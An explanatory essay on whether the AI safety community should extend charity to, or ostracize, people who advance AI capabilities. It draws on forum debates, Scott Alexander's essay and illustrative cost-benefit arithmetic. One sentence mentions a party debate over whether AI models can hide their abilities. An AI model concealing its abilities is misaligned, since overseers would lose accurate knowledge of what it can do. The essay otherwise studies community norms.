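# Charity or Ostracism: How the AI Safety Community Treats People Who Advance AI Capabilities

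## The two norms and the community that argues over them

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence might kill everyone are friends with the people building it. The two groups go to the same parties, post on the same forums and often work for the same companies. Since 2022 they have argued over whether someone who makes AI systems more powerful should get the benefit of the doubt or face social penalties for that work.

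Suppose a guest at a party thinks AI may end the human race, and another guest tells her that he trains larger models at OpenAI. She could ask him about his work as she would ask anybody, tell him she thinks it is dangerous, or walk off and later ask the host why he was invited. In *agrippa's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrippa wrote about being in her position repeatedly. One person who sold AI products had shrugged at every ethical question, and agrippa felt that the community's manners required treating the job as a normal one.

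Journalists who have spent time in this scene describe the same mixing. *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a New Yorker article, describes a gathering where a coder who had left OpenAI for a safety nonprofit debated with a graduate student whether an AI model can hide its abilities. The writer Jasmine Sun attends the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI scene and interviews researchers off the record. Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, wrote that some of these researchers see a chance that their technology will kill everyone and build it anyway. So a guest who builds AI and a guest who works on safety may agree about the danger and differ only over what work a person who believes in it should do.

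### The terms

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, such as training a larger model or finding a cheaper way to train one. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, and it includes alignment research, which tries to make them do what people intend. People in the field dispute where to draw the line, since a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and all three employ people in both kinds of research.

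The safety community consists of overlapping groups: effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good; rationalists, whose movement grew up around online writing about clear reasoning; and researchers who work on or worry about catastrophic risk from AI. It has no membership list and no body that can expel someone from all of it. A social rule exists only to the extent that individuals, hosts, funders and forum moderators act on it.

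Under the charitability norm, members of this community presume that someone who works on capabilities is acting in good faith, and that person stays socially welcome. Under the ostracism norm, that person loses status, invitations, friendship or cooperation because of the work. The labels come from someone who replied to agrippa, preferring the "current charitability norms" to the "ostracism norms" agrippa had proposed.

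The word "current" seems to have been accurate. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked his readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace were both well-loved branches, their members went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg could tire of protest and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, and that the most common question from readers of his posts on the subject was why the movement was not more hostile to AI companies. Alexander opposed a campaign of hostility and agrippa wanted something close to one, but they described people's behavior the same way. Both descriptions are insiders' impressions, not based on any count.

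A third possibility is a conditional norm, which grants good standing only to people who meet stated terms, such as a public commitment or candour about risk. In the same thread, agrippa raised this idea, arguing that effective altruists already expected proof of altruism from people who set out to get rich for charity and could expect something similar from people in AI.

### From private disagreement to exclusion

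A social cost is any informal penalty, from open disapproval to exclusion, that involves neither the law nor violence. When Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten what a more hostile movement might do, he immediately ruled out violent and illegal acts, partly because they would destroy the movement's support. His first example of what it could do was to "glare a little" at a friend who goes into capabilities research. The definition also covers much heavier penalties, and people who say they are for or against "ostracism" often have different penalties in mind.

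Private disagreement does almost no harm to the other person. One participant in agrippa's thread thought there were too few disincentives to capabilities work and resolved to tell people doing it that their work was very harmful, while staying cordial with them. Open criticism is harsher because colleagues and future employers can read it. Loss of status is the next step. agrippa reasoned that a community that looks up to people for doing good ought to look down on people who do the opposite. This requires no announcement or confrontation, only that others stop being impressed.

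The next step up is to withhold a benefit, as when a host doesn't invite someone or a mentor declines to recommend a job. agrippa complained that 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, did the reverse by continuing to advertise ordinary posts at OpenAI. Ending a friendship is harsher and more personal. One writer in the thread said, without elaborating, that they refuse to associate with anyone doing serious capabilities research. The most severe sanction is exclusion from events. agrippa asked what legal conduct, other than sexual misconduct, could get a person thrown out of effective altruist spaces if advancing capabilities could not.

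The order is rough, since losing an old friend may hurt more than missing a conference. The steps also differ in who has to act. One person can voice disapproval or end a friendship alone, but barring a whole class of people from a conference takes an organiser who will write the rule, decide who counts as a capabilities researcher, and take responsibility for mistakes.

Few people defend either end of this range. agrippa saw "a strong argument for ostracization" but, when questioned, settled on the threat of conditional shunning. One participant preferred charity, at least until newcomers could learn as much by doing alignment work directly. Another doubted that a small community could ostracize a much larger one without driving people away from alignment, but made an exception for the most reckless researchers.

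Some of the heated disagreement came from people talking about different groups. A commenter who called ostracism "a huge error" was defending safety-conscious researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. agrippa had already excluded people who maintain that safety research requires some advance in capabilities, and was complaining about those who do a lab's ordinary commercial work with no safety purpose, so both could be right.

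### Companies, leaders and staff

The same penalty also affects organisations and individuals differently. One participant in the thread was comfortable criticising large organisations in public but hesitant to criticise individual researchers that way, and preferred to persuade them privately to move into alignment. The organisation this participant had in mind was CSET, a policy research centre in Washington. CSET had published recommendations for maintaining the growth of AI capabilities without mentioning catastrophic risk, even though Open Philanthropy, a safety-minded funder, had given more than $50 million to set it up, according to the participant.

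People can criticize a company's policy without straining friendships, because they don't meet the company socially. Criticism of its leaders is more personal, but they choose what the company trains and releases, speak for it in public, and can respond. An engineer three levels down has less control over those choices. The engineer may also have joined to work on safety, or to learn skills for safety work later, and an acquaintance at a party has little way to check.

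Stigma removes these distinctions because it attaches disapproval to a whole occupation, not only to one person's acts. agrippa drew comparisons of this kind to lobbyists for the nuclear arms industry and to gain-of-function researchers, biologists who alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Each comparison encourages listeners to decide how to treat people in an occupation before meeting any of them.

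In practice, it is hard to criticize a company without the criticism reaching its staff. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that a shaming campaign might slow a lab down either by changing its leaders' minds or by leading employees to grumble and quit. The second route works only if employees feel the disapproval themselves, so a campaign that names only the company may still depend on making its engineers uncomfortable at parties.

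### How the two groups came to share a social world

By 2021 the safety community had close ties to the labs. According to Alexander's short history on Astral Codex Ten, people worried about AI safety had started the leading capabilities companies for safety reasons.

DeepMind was founded first, in 2010. Its cofounder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Another cofounder, Demis Hassabis, has said that it might be best to pause improvements as systems approached that level and have the world's best mathematicians help establish their limits. Alexander suggested, in what he called speculation, that the founders hoped to gather the talent in one careful team so that nobody would have to race.

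OpenAI followed in 2015. The press described it as Elon Musk's attempt to keep AI from destroying the world. Sam Altman, its cofounder and later chief executive, said around then that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Having a second careful company was incompatible with the hope of a single team. Alexander thought that creating OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and admitted he had not worked out what the founders were thinking.

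In 2021, a group of OpenAI's safety researchers left and founded Anthropic, which they presented as an even more safety-conscious alternative. It later raised $580 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of that money came from rationalists and effective altruists who found the safety pitch convincing.

Alexander was a member of the community and relied largely on headlines and public remarks. Those remarks show that the founders voiced the worry early, but they are weaker evidence that the worry motivated them, since an ambitious founder with other motives would have had good reason to say similar things. The difference may not have mattered much to the community's social life, because the founders voiced its concerns and hired its members either way.

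Funders had considered this kind of involvement for years. Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed Paul Christiano, then a young theorist of AI risk, when it was considering whether to enter the field. According to its notes, he thought that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI but that other considerations offset this, and he was highly uncertain about the net effect. The notes also record the point that a safety-minded funder would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if it funded some work that sped up AI, because its presence might push other researchers towards safety.

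Christiano's own career followed the same logic. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he went from a doctorate in learning theory to alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then to the independent Alignment Research Center. In *AMA*, Christiano (2021) took questions from AI Alignment Forum readers that April, soon after leaving OpenAI. One asked whether people interested in alignment should still apply there. Christiano said that he had left mainly to do more theoretical work, and that it was not a complete coincidence that others had left at about the same time. He still thought OpenAI was a good place for people who wanted to align the most advanced models in practice, and DeepMind and Google reasonable choices too.

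His reason is inside influence, the theory that cautious people reduce risk by working within a frontier lab. He argued that humanity might fail at alignment even if the problem is not especially hard, because developers do a poor job of it in the final rush. A team that has already practised on the best available models and earned its colleagues' trust would do a better job. This was easy to believe because two of the biggest safety teams in the world were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Alexander judged that they did good work with generous funding and access to the latest models. Anyone who wanted a job in AI safety therefore had strong reasons to look for one at the companies that worried people most.

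The overlap has lasted. In 2026 Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed it.

### A dispute about acceleration in 2021

Christiano's readers also pressed him on whether this closeness did harm. One asked him to imagine that, a century later, his research had clearly turned out bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. Christiano gave five possibilities in rough order of plausibility. The third was that he had provided "social cover for irresponsible projects" that wanted to appear to contribute to alignment. Critics now call this safety-washing, which means using safety staff or research to make a dangerous project look responsible. His fifth possibility was that the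 work he called alignment had itself hastened the arrival of dangerous AI.

He thought the second danger deserved little weight. He said that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, which he wasn't doing, he would be a small part of that effort. He was a much larger part of the work that the world would miss out on if AI advanced faster.

A reply in the thread disputed the word "small". It argued that if the safety community is broadly correct about AI, its members know some important things about how the technology will develop that most researchers have got wrong, and so might contribute as much to progress as a much larger fraction of the field. As a hypothetical example, suppose safety-minded people are 2% of AI researchers. They would account for 2% of progress if they were as productive as everyone else, but about 17% if each were ten times as productive because they knew which direction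 would pay off.

Later forum discussions credit Beth Barnes, who went on to found the AI evaluation group METR, with predicting in this session that safety researchers would speed up AI. The reply just described appears to be the comment they refer to, but it is milder than those discussions suggest. Its argument is conditional and includes no date or quantity, and its author granted that Christiano's overall point still stood.

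If starting a company counts as a contribution to capabilities, the founding of the labs fits the reply better than it fits Christiano's estimate. People who took superintelligence seriously when most researchers did not went on to found three of the leading AI companies. How much they sped up AI depends on replaceability, the share of a person's work that someone else would have done if that person had declined the job. The founders brought the models forward by a year if Google would have built the same ones a year later without DeepMind's or OpenAI's example, and by much more if no other company would have paid for such large models until somebody had shown that they worked.

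## 2022: The proposal to ostracize and the case for keeping talent

In 2022 agrippa asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why, if the movement agreed that capabilities research was terrible, agrippa kept meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople in it. In *All of agrippa's Comments + Replies*, a page of comments on the rationalist forum LessWrong, agrippa recalled writing the post after meeting yet another capabilities researcher. She was a guest at a fellowship run by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a major donor to effective altruist causes.

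### A subject that manners kept closed

agrippa objected to the silence around the work as well as to the work. Asking someone whether their job was harmful would break the norm of charity, so agrippa felt unable even to begin the conversation. Charity helps when the other person may have a good reason that you haven't thought of. But agrippa argued that some groups "are actually doing bad shit for no good reason", and that a person who extends charity to them ends up unable to notice it. This was the point of the comparison with arms lobbyists and gain-of-function researchers. agrippa did not want to meet such people at parties and have to pretend not to be frightened.

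agrippa guessed that at least a fifth of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was terrible, and expected a disagreement of that size to produce a public fight. It would have been easier to accept if people had fought, drawn their lines and then agreed to get along, but that hadn't happened. The fifth was only an impression, though even a much smaller minority might be expected to argue about something it thinks could kill everyone. On LessWrong agrippa explained the quiet as an unwritten rule of effective altruism: members tolerate people who work within the status quo, for fear of making enemies of powerful groups, and they enforce this tolerance strongly without ever discussing it.

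agrippa's complaint was also personal. They thought of effective altruism as a support group for people who cannot accept things that everyone around them accepts, such as the treatment of animals or the neglect of poor people abroad. People outside the movement might tell someone who works on dangerous pathogens that the work sounds neat. agrippa was disturbed to hear people inside the movement talk about AI in the same tone.

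Some participants were sympathetic. One was glad that agrippa had raised the subject and thought charity could go much too far. This participant suspected that some newcomers had become excited about AI and a friendly, well-funded movement at the same time, and now wanted any job that involved both. They might or might not mean it when they said they would eventually work on safety.

### Learning the skills, and who takes the job instead

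Richard Ngo wrote the reply that preferred "current charitability norms." His forum profile later listed his job as AI governance research at OpenAI and described him as a former safety research engineer. He granted that capabilities work might be one of the most harmful things a person could do directly, though he was fairly uncertain about that. He thought it was also one of the most valuable ways to learn. He expected the tradeoff to be closer once people could learn as easily by working on alignment from the start, but thought charity might still be better for attracting talent.

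The argument depends on safety researchers needing to know how to train a large model, alter it and work out why it misbehaves. In 2022 a person could learn much of this fastest at a company that was training large models, beside engineers who had already done it. If the community shuns everyone who takes such a job, it loses the engineers who would later have moved to safety work, just as they become useful. Another participant wrote that even a career spent half on capabilities and half on safety would probably be much better than a career outside AI.

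agrippa asked for evidence. How many effective altruists had adopted this plan, and how many of them had ended up in safety? agrippa's own impression was that most never reached the second half. Nobody in the thread produced a count. The doubt is reasonable, because somebody who spends five years at a lab acquires a salary, a specialism and friends there, and each makes it harder to leave. But agrippa had no count either, and the participants were trading impressions about the one number that mattered most to the argument.

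agrippa also doubted that the plan would help even if people kept to it. In Agrippa, in *All of Agrippa's Comments + Replies*, the Effective Altruism Forum's own page of the user's comments, there are two models of the problem. In one, building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, leads to doom, and the only safe choice is not to build it. In the other, safety research has to be some distance ahead by the time capabilities reach a dangerous level. agrippa thought that each alignment researcher made much slower progress than each capabilities researcher. On the second model, then, a person who gave one year to capabilities and ten to alignment would still have done harm. On the first, the result was worse.

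Participants in another forum discussion questioned how much harm people do by studying AI. One had spent six months studying reinforcement learning and transformers, the design behind most large language models, and argued that this hadn't sped up AI progress because it produced nothing the field couldn't already do. Another suggested learning by rebuilding published results and testing how robust they were. If that works, learning is less harmful than agrippa feared, but the case for taking a job at a lab is also weaker, since people can rebuild published results elsewhere.

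The participant who had spent six months studying also predicted that most alignment researchers wouldn't count a startup that sells access to existing models as capabilities work. By that standard, some of the salespeople agrippa complained about wouldn't be doing capabilities work. But agrippa had already objected to more economic activity around capabilities as well as to the research. Even if a seller develops nothing new, sales can help pay for the next model.

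The replies also discussed what happens when a cautious person refuses a job. One participant listed several points on which the disagreement might depend and gave the most weight to replacement: if effective altruists systematically avoid the leading labs, the labs will hire people who care less about safety. A lab with money will normally fill an open position and train much the same model on much the same schedule, but with one fewer employee who might start a safety team or object to a careless release. The participant credited safety-minded staff with building the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and expected them to help coordinate a responsible deployment later.

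The participant also gave some credence to two arguments about delay itself. AI might relieve poverty and disease, so slowing it could harm the people it would have helped. And if several labs approached powerful AI together, each would be tempted to cut corners to finish first, so having fewer labs in the lead might make it easier to agree on a delay. The participant was less moved by the claim that safety researchers can do little until they have more advanced systems to study.

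*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, a LessWrong post, defends that last claim with the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. Researchers did not yet know how to give an AI the kind of theory of mind the post discusses. Once capabilities had advanced far enough to make it possible, they might use what they had learned to solve a crucial part of alignment. On this view, some capabilities work is a precondition for safety work. The argument supports building the abilities that alignment needs, which is much narrower than what a commercial lab does.

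agrippa accepted that people on the inside might be useful but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher at the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could have done to lower the risk of nuclear war. agrippa said this wasn't meant as a total dismissal, and agreed that the record of the safety teams at the labs was relevant.

The replacement argument holds only if other people could do an employee's technical work about as fast but would probably be less cautious. If they would be slower, taking the job speeds up AI, and if they would be just as cautious, taking it protects nobody. An ordinary engineer with strong views about safety may meet both conditions. Exceptional researchers are harder to replace, and labs compete hardest for them. Replacement also gets harder as more people refuse. A lab can easily replace one engineer, but if hundreds of the best-qualified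 candidates stay away, it has to hire less qualified people.

### Whose good opinion matters

The participant who thought the safety community was too small to ostracize capabilities researchers also feared that trying would turn people away from alignment. A capabilities researcher who loses invitations from effective altruists may feel little beyond irritation, because they still have colleagues, conferences and a profession that admires their work. They may then tell those colleagues that alignment people are hostile.

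agrippa replied that this argument could excuse almost anything, since people who behave badly outnumber a small ethical movement on nearly every issue. Nobody would say that effective altruists should admire young-earth creationists because there are so many of them. agrippa also made a mock proposal: if the aim was to win over a larger group, why not celebrate capabilities research even more?

The serious part of the answer was about local status, a person's standing among the people they know and want to impress. agrippa was vegan partly because of social pressure from people they considered the smartest and coolest in the world, even though those people were a tiny minority. agrippa doubted that anyone makes their friends more ethical by avoiding all disapproval.

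Another participant pointed out that effective altruists might be the smartest people in agrippa's circle but not in the circles of top machine learning researchers. agrippa agreed that effective altruists did not have the highest status in the world, and claimed only that their opinion mattered to people near them. A considerable number of effective altruists seemed to be going into capabilities work, and agrippa wanted to know how that number compared with the number coming from everywhere else. If many of the recruits were effective altruists, they could hear the community's opinion before they took the job.

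This answer makes the proposal more practical, but it also means the community could lose more by adopting it. Those who care what effective altruists think of them mostly belong to the movement already or hope to join it, and Ngo was counting on the same people to move into safety later. A member who took a lab job to learn may lose most of their friends when the community withdraws its approval, while a researcher who has never heard of alignment loses nothing. So the norm has the most power over the people whom supporters of the talent argument most want to keep, and whether that is good depends on whether those people respond by leaving the lab or the community.

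The participant who resolved to call capabilities work very harmful while staying cordial was trying to avoid that choice. This approach would end the silence that agrippa complained about, without anyone having to decide who counts as a capabilities researcher before speaking to them. It also lets the speaker and listener stay in contact in case the listener later changes their mind. But it requires the speaker to stay friendly with someone whose work frightens them, which agrippa no longer wanted to do. It also barely changes the listener's status, so it would fail if status is what motivates people, as agrippa believed.

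### Pledges in exchange for charity

agrippa took the model for a conditional norm from their own business. They ran a cryptocurrency venture group whose members had promised that everything any one of them made above $2 million after tax would go to effective altruist causes. They made the promise before they had the money. Members did not expect outsiders to believe in their good intentions without it, and agrippa said the group actively promoted the idea that it should get no charity without a track record.

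In AI too, agrippa argued, a person could have good reasons for doing what looks exactly like harmful work, but that didn't justify giving everybody the benefit of the doubt. A specific pledge would separate people who meant to help from those who only said so, and the threat of shunning would give people a reason to make one.

agrippa admitted that the terms were less obvious for AI than for money. The venture group's pledge states an amount and a destination, and anyone with access to the accounts can check it. An engineer who promises to "work on safety eventually" has set no date and can claim to be keeping the promise for an entire career. Suppose the engineer promises instead to leave capabilities work within three years. Friends can check that, but it may force out someone who is about to gain real influence, and the employer can change the engineer's duties without changing the job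 title.

One reply to the thread predicted that ostracism would only backfire and push people further away, and there was also a complaint that it would end the open exchange of ideas. agrippa had started from the same worry about the opposite norm, charity, under which nobody felt free to ask the question. Critics hold back under a norm of charity, but ostracism also makes some people keep quiet, since a lab employee who wants to talk through doubts about the job might sensibly hide where they work.

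### The arithmetic of recruitment

agrippa summed up the kind of maths they attributed to Ngo as the thought that one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers the community tolerated or enabled seemed worth it. Nobody had measured that ratio. It is still useful for seeing what the disagreement depends on. The calculation below is an illustration and did not appear in the thread.

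Let B be the benefit from one additional safety researcher, measured as a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Let H be the harm from the work of one capabilities researcher over the same period, measured in the same units. Let r be replaceability, on a scale from 0 to 1. If others would have done a share r of the work anyway, each capabilities researcher adds only (1 − r)H. Five of them add 5(1 − r)H. Tolerating all five in order to gain one safety researcher therefore pays when

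B > 5(1 − r)H, or equivalently B/H > 5(1 − r).

If others would have done 80% of the work, r is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 1, so a safety researcher has to do more good than a capabilities researcher does harm. If others would have done only 20%, the safety researcher has to do more than four times as much good as the capabilities researcher does harm. Two people who agree on the five-to-one ratio and on the value of safety research can still reach opposite conclusions if only one thinks labs can easily replace their staff.

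The calculation leaves out the harm that the future safety researcher does while learning. If this person's time in capabilities does as much harm as one ordinary capabilities researcher, then the harm from six people has to be weighed against the benefit from one, and the threshold rises to 6(1 − r).

| Replaceability (r) | B/H needed, ignoring harm while learning | B/H needed, counting harm while learning |
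|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The participants' own claims can be put into the same terms. A career split evenly between capabilities and safety work does good overall if B/H exceeds 1 − r, which is easy when replaceability is high. agrippa's claim that one year on capabilities outweighs ten on alignment implies that B/H is less than 0.1, before allowing for replacement. With five times as much capabilities work as safety work, tolerance could then do good overall only if others would have done more than 98% of the capabilities work anyway. If agrippa's first model is right and alignment cannot be solved in time, B is close to zero and tolerance does more harm than good at any realistic value of r. agrippa had also raised this possibility in the thread, suggesting that safety research might conclude only that a system is unsafe and that the builders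 might carry on regardless.

So the participants' estimates of B/H differed by a factor of ten or more, and being more polite would not resolve a disagreement that large.

The formula also assumes that ostracism stops all five capabilities researchers and loses the one safety researcher. A real norm would deter only some capabilities researchers and drive away only some future safety researchers. If d is the share deterred and q the share driven away, tolerance is better when B/H exceeds 5(1 − r) × d/q. With r = 0.2, the original threshold was 4. If the norm deters 10% of capabilities researchers but drives away 50% of future safety researchers, the threshold falls to 0.8 and tolerance looks much better. Swapping those shares raises the threshold to 20 and makes ostracism look much better. Ngo and the participant who worried about numbers expected something like the first case, and agrippa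 expected something like the second, but none of them had data on either share.

Hostility can also drive away people who were never going to work at a lab. In a later note disclosing that he worked at OpenAI, Ngo imagined a future in which the smartest young machine learning researchers kept coming to AI safety spaces because those were the best places to talk about the models. Some of them may become interested in alignment and stay, but they are unlikely to come if they expect to be judged. Tolerance of capabilities work drives people away too. agrippa later wrote that they found it so upsetting to see people do capabilities work and call themselves effective altruists that they mostly avoided such situations. People who leave for that reason probably care a good deal about risk, and the simple argument for keeping talent doesn't count them.

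A less careful substitute may also do more harm with the same work, which complicates the replacement argument. With r at 0.8, taking the job adds no net harm if the substitute's work would be 25% more harmful, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the substitute would be worse than that, the cautious person reduces risk by accepting. This strong conclusion rests on a small assumption, which anyone considering a well-paid job has an incentive to believe.

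Finally, the sum requires sorting researchers into two groups. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, called the usual distinction confused and argued that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. A single paper may add to both B and H. Ngo has since said that agrippa's position in 2022 was closer to right than his own, but that both of them should have asked whether anyone could draw the line clearly enough to decide whom to ostracize.

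### Whether the builders knew

agrippa had complained mostly about individuals at parties. In mid-2022 Kerry Vaughan criticised whole organisations on Twitter, accusing groups that were trying to build AGI of recklessly endangering the world because they knew the risks and carried on. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts a podcast about ideas, asked for reactions. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, collected some of the replies and added his own.

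Vaughan's charge of recklessness requires that the builders saw the danger and went ahead anyway. If they failed to notice a danger that a careful person would have seen, they were negligent instead. Michael Page welcomed the conversation but denied that the builders were aware of the risks. He thought nobody had laid out the case very clearly, and that effective altruists tended to start from the conclusion. He also thought that people who claim a technology will kill everyone should carry a high burden of proof.

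Vaughan was surprised, since worries about catastrophe seemed to have been central to OpenAI's creation, and asked whether people there had really not discussed them widely. After adding caveats, Page confirmed that they had not ("In short, correct").

A LessWrong commenter found this puzzling for the same reason. If the founders of the leading labs were among the first people to worry about AI, they had apparently hired staff to build it without making sure the staff shared that worry. One reply suggested that OpenAI might have been unable to hire the best researchers if it had also selected for concern about risk. Its author knew a couple of people at DeepMind and said none of them worked there mainly to reduce such risks. This account is plausible because a lab that hires for technical skill will mostly get people who are there for technical reasons, though a couple of acquaintances are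 thin evidence about a large company.

If Page was right, Vaughan's accusation fits the leaders better than the staff. A founder who has said publicly that AI could end the world can't claim not to know the risk. An engineer who has never heard the argument in any detail may have been careless in not looking for it, but hasn't knowingly gambled with anyone's life. That engineer could reasonably resent being penalized for ignoring a warning they never received.

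Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was sceptical of Page's explanation. He thought it was very hard to convince people that their own job did harm, and quoted the remark that a man struggles to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Better arguments would not easily overcome that incentive. This kind of ignorance is a weaker excuse, because the person could have learned but had a reason not to.

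Bensinger disagreed with parts of both views. He listed dozens of introductions to AI risk, written over many years for readers of every kind, and thought almost any one of them should have been enough. He also rejected the high burden of proof for people who were building AI themselves. He thought they should start checking for a serious danger on less evidence than a bystander would need, though they should need no less evidence to believe in it. He borrowed an example about a toll bridge, in which a cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers will use it as expected, and a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most in heavily loaded trucks. Bensinger wanted AI builders to think like the engineer and called failing to do so negligence.

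Bensinger thought salary explained only a small part of the problem. Machine learning researchers could discuss AGI far more without coming close to resigning, and many could easily find other good jobs. But researchers who became worried usually kept quiet for fear of sounding strange or seeming to attack the field. So the worry spread slowly, and each person who felt it thought they were nearly alone. Bensinger wanted everyone to be far blunter about what they believed. That would give agrippa the open argument they had found missing at parties, without anyone being disinvited.

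A commenter who had worked in an AI lab at a large technology company doubted that arguments would have much effect. Raising the dangers of AGI over lunch there was a faux pas, because it distracted people from their work and implied that the thing they all cared about was harmful. It also lowered the speaker's standing by marking them as "one of those LessWrong people". The commenter believed that most practitioners took their moral views from social feedback and thought about ethics at work only as far as others rewarded them for it or punished them for avoiding it.

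The commenter's example was a new open letter condemning Yannic Kilcher, for which Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, was gathering signatures. Kilcher had trained a language model on millions of posts from a hateful section of the website 4chan, then let it post there more than 30,000 times without saying that it was a bot. Prominent researchers signed the letter within a day. Machine learning researchers were evidently willing to shame a colleague in public, in this case over a harm that their profession already recognised. If the commenter was right about how practitioners form their views, agrippa was correct that status changes behaviour, but what counted inside that lab was status among other machine learning researchers, and being associated with the safety community reduced it.

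## 2022: Would shaming hit the most careful companies first?

agrippa and Ngo argued mostly about what ostracism would do to the people who faced it. In August 2022 Scott Alexander asked what hostility would do to the competition between companies. His essay on Astral Codex Ten opens with the imaginary community in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and then tries to explain why the AI safety community hadn't split the way oil companies and environmentalists have.

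Alexander took the case for a split seriously. Many people in AI safety think that superintelligent AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align it, and that the best hope is to delay it until somebody does. Working to build it faster seems to do the opposite. Alexander also thought environmentalists had shown that hostility can work, because the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

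### The companies that can feel shame

Alexander's main objection concerns the race to build AGI. If many companies compete, each will do the safety work needed to make its product function and have little time for more distant or theoretical dangers. A single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. So he wanted the leading teams to stay ahead, as long as they were the ones that cared about safety.

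In 2022 he thought the three leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also the most careful. Safety was part of their culture, and people there knew safety advocates and took the advocates' arguments seriously. A campaign of shame would therefore hurt these three most. He placed Facebook and Salesforce just behind them and thought both cared less about safety. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible." If the three leaders slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that the campaign had barely touched.

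Alexander asked whether readers would prefer that OpenAI get superintelligence in 2040 or that Facebook get it in 2044. The second option would give alignment researchers four more years. But he expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by then, even if they took extra time and money, and he didn't expect that of Facebook. He said that he had made up both years, and that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, the thirty extra years might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would pay attention.

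Whether shaming the careful company reduces the risk depends on how long it delays superintelligence. As an illustration, with numbers that aren't Alexander's, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company builds superintelligence in 2040 and 30% if the careless one does, and each year of delay removes 5% of the remaining risk. If the careless company builds it in 2044 instead, the risk is about 24%, which is still worse than 20%. It takes about eight years of delay to break even, and after thirty years the risk is about 6%. If the careful company is only slightly safer, with a risk of 27%, two years are enough. So a person can agree with Alexander about which companies feel shame and still favour shaming them, if they think the careful companies aren't much safer or their rivals are a long way behind.

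Within one country, laws would avoid the problem of affecting only the most careful companies, since they also bind companies that ignore shaming. Alexander imagined organized labor, anti-tech conservatives and people worried about surveillance or biased algorithms forming a coalition to slow AI. He also imagined regulations that would let only three big companies research AGI, and make them do it slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian", he disliked that idea but would accept it if nothing else worked.

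The biggest difficulty was China, where American rules don't apply and the government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Alexander therefore added a third option to the comparison, in which China gets superintelligence in 2048. An agreement with China sounded really hard to him, but when he told people in AI policy this, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

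### What an open conflict could cost

Alexander also described the companies and the safety community as allies. If the community declared war on capabilities research, he suggested, it might lose the companies' safety teams and their access to the latest models.

Shaming might also alienate researchers who had not yet taken a side. Most AI researchers outside safety were students, academics or contributors to open-source projects, and Alexander thought they were neutral or positive about safety. If the community did all it could to stop AI research, these researchers might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile group that wants to destroy their way of life. Safety teams would still win over a few, but with more difficulty.

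Finally, companies on good terms with the community might agree to temporary measures. Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get everyone to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. If Hassabis did pause DeepMind's work near superintelligence, other friendly companies might join him. Alexander judged the case for turning against the companies to be "pretty slim."

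These are predictions, and Alexander gave no example of a company that had cut off a safety team because of outside criticism. He had begun with people who glare a little at a friend, but the losses he listed would follow from much stronger hostility. A lab is unlikely to close a useful safety team because people are cold to its engineers at parties. It might well stop inviting outside researchers to test its models if those researchers were also campaigning to shut it down.

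Many readers took *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as a case against slowing AI at all, but Alexander wasn't against slowing it. In a September 2022 note, preserved on an archive page for the essay, he said he had meant to give an overview of different opinions. By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority, and he asked them to stop in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*. He had been trying to get past a stage when somebody wrote every few weeks that the community should slow AI down, everybody agreed, and nothing happened.

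### A lab with 100 staff

Shame also drives out some of a company's employees more than others. In another illustration, with numbers that none of the participants proposed, a lab has 100 staff. Thirty of them are cautious, meaning that they worry about catastrophic risk and will object to plans they think are dangerous, and many of these 30 have friends in the safety community. A shaming campaign drives out 18 of the cautious staff (60%) and 7 of the others (10%). The lab still has 75 staff, but only 12 are cautious, so their share has fallen from 30% to 16%.

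Now suppose the lab fills the 25 vacancies, but only 10% of the recruits are cautious because the campaign deters cautious people from applying. On average, it gains 2.5 cautious employees, so 14.5% of its staff are now cautious. To get back to 30%, it would need 18 of the 25 recruits to be cautious.

The lab is now less cautious, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. If it doesn't fill the vacancies, it has lost a quarter of its workforce and will probably make slower progress. If managers never listened to the cautious staff, losing them changes little except how much work gets done.

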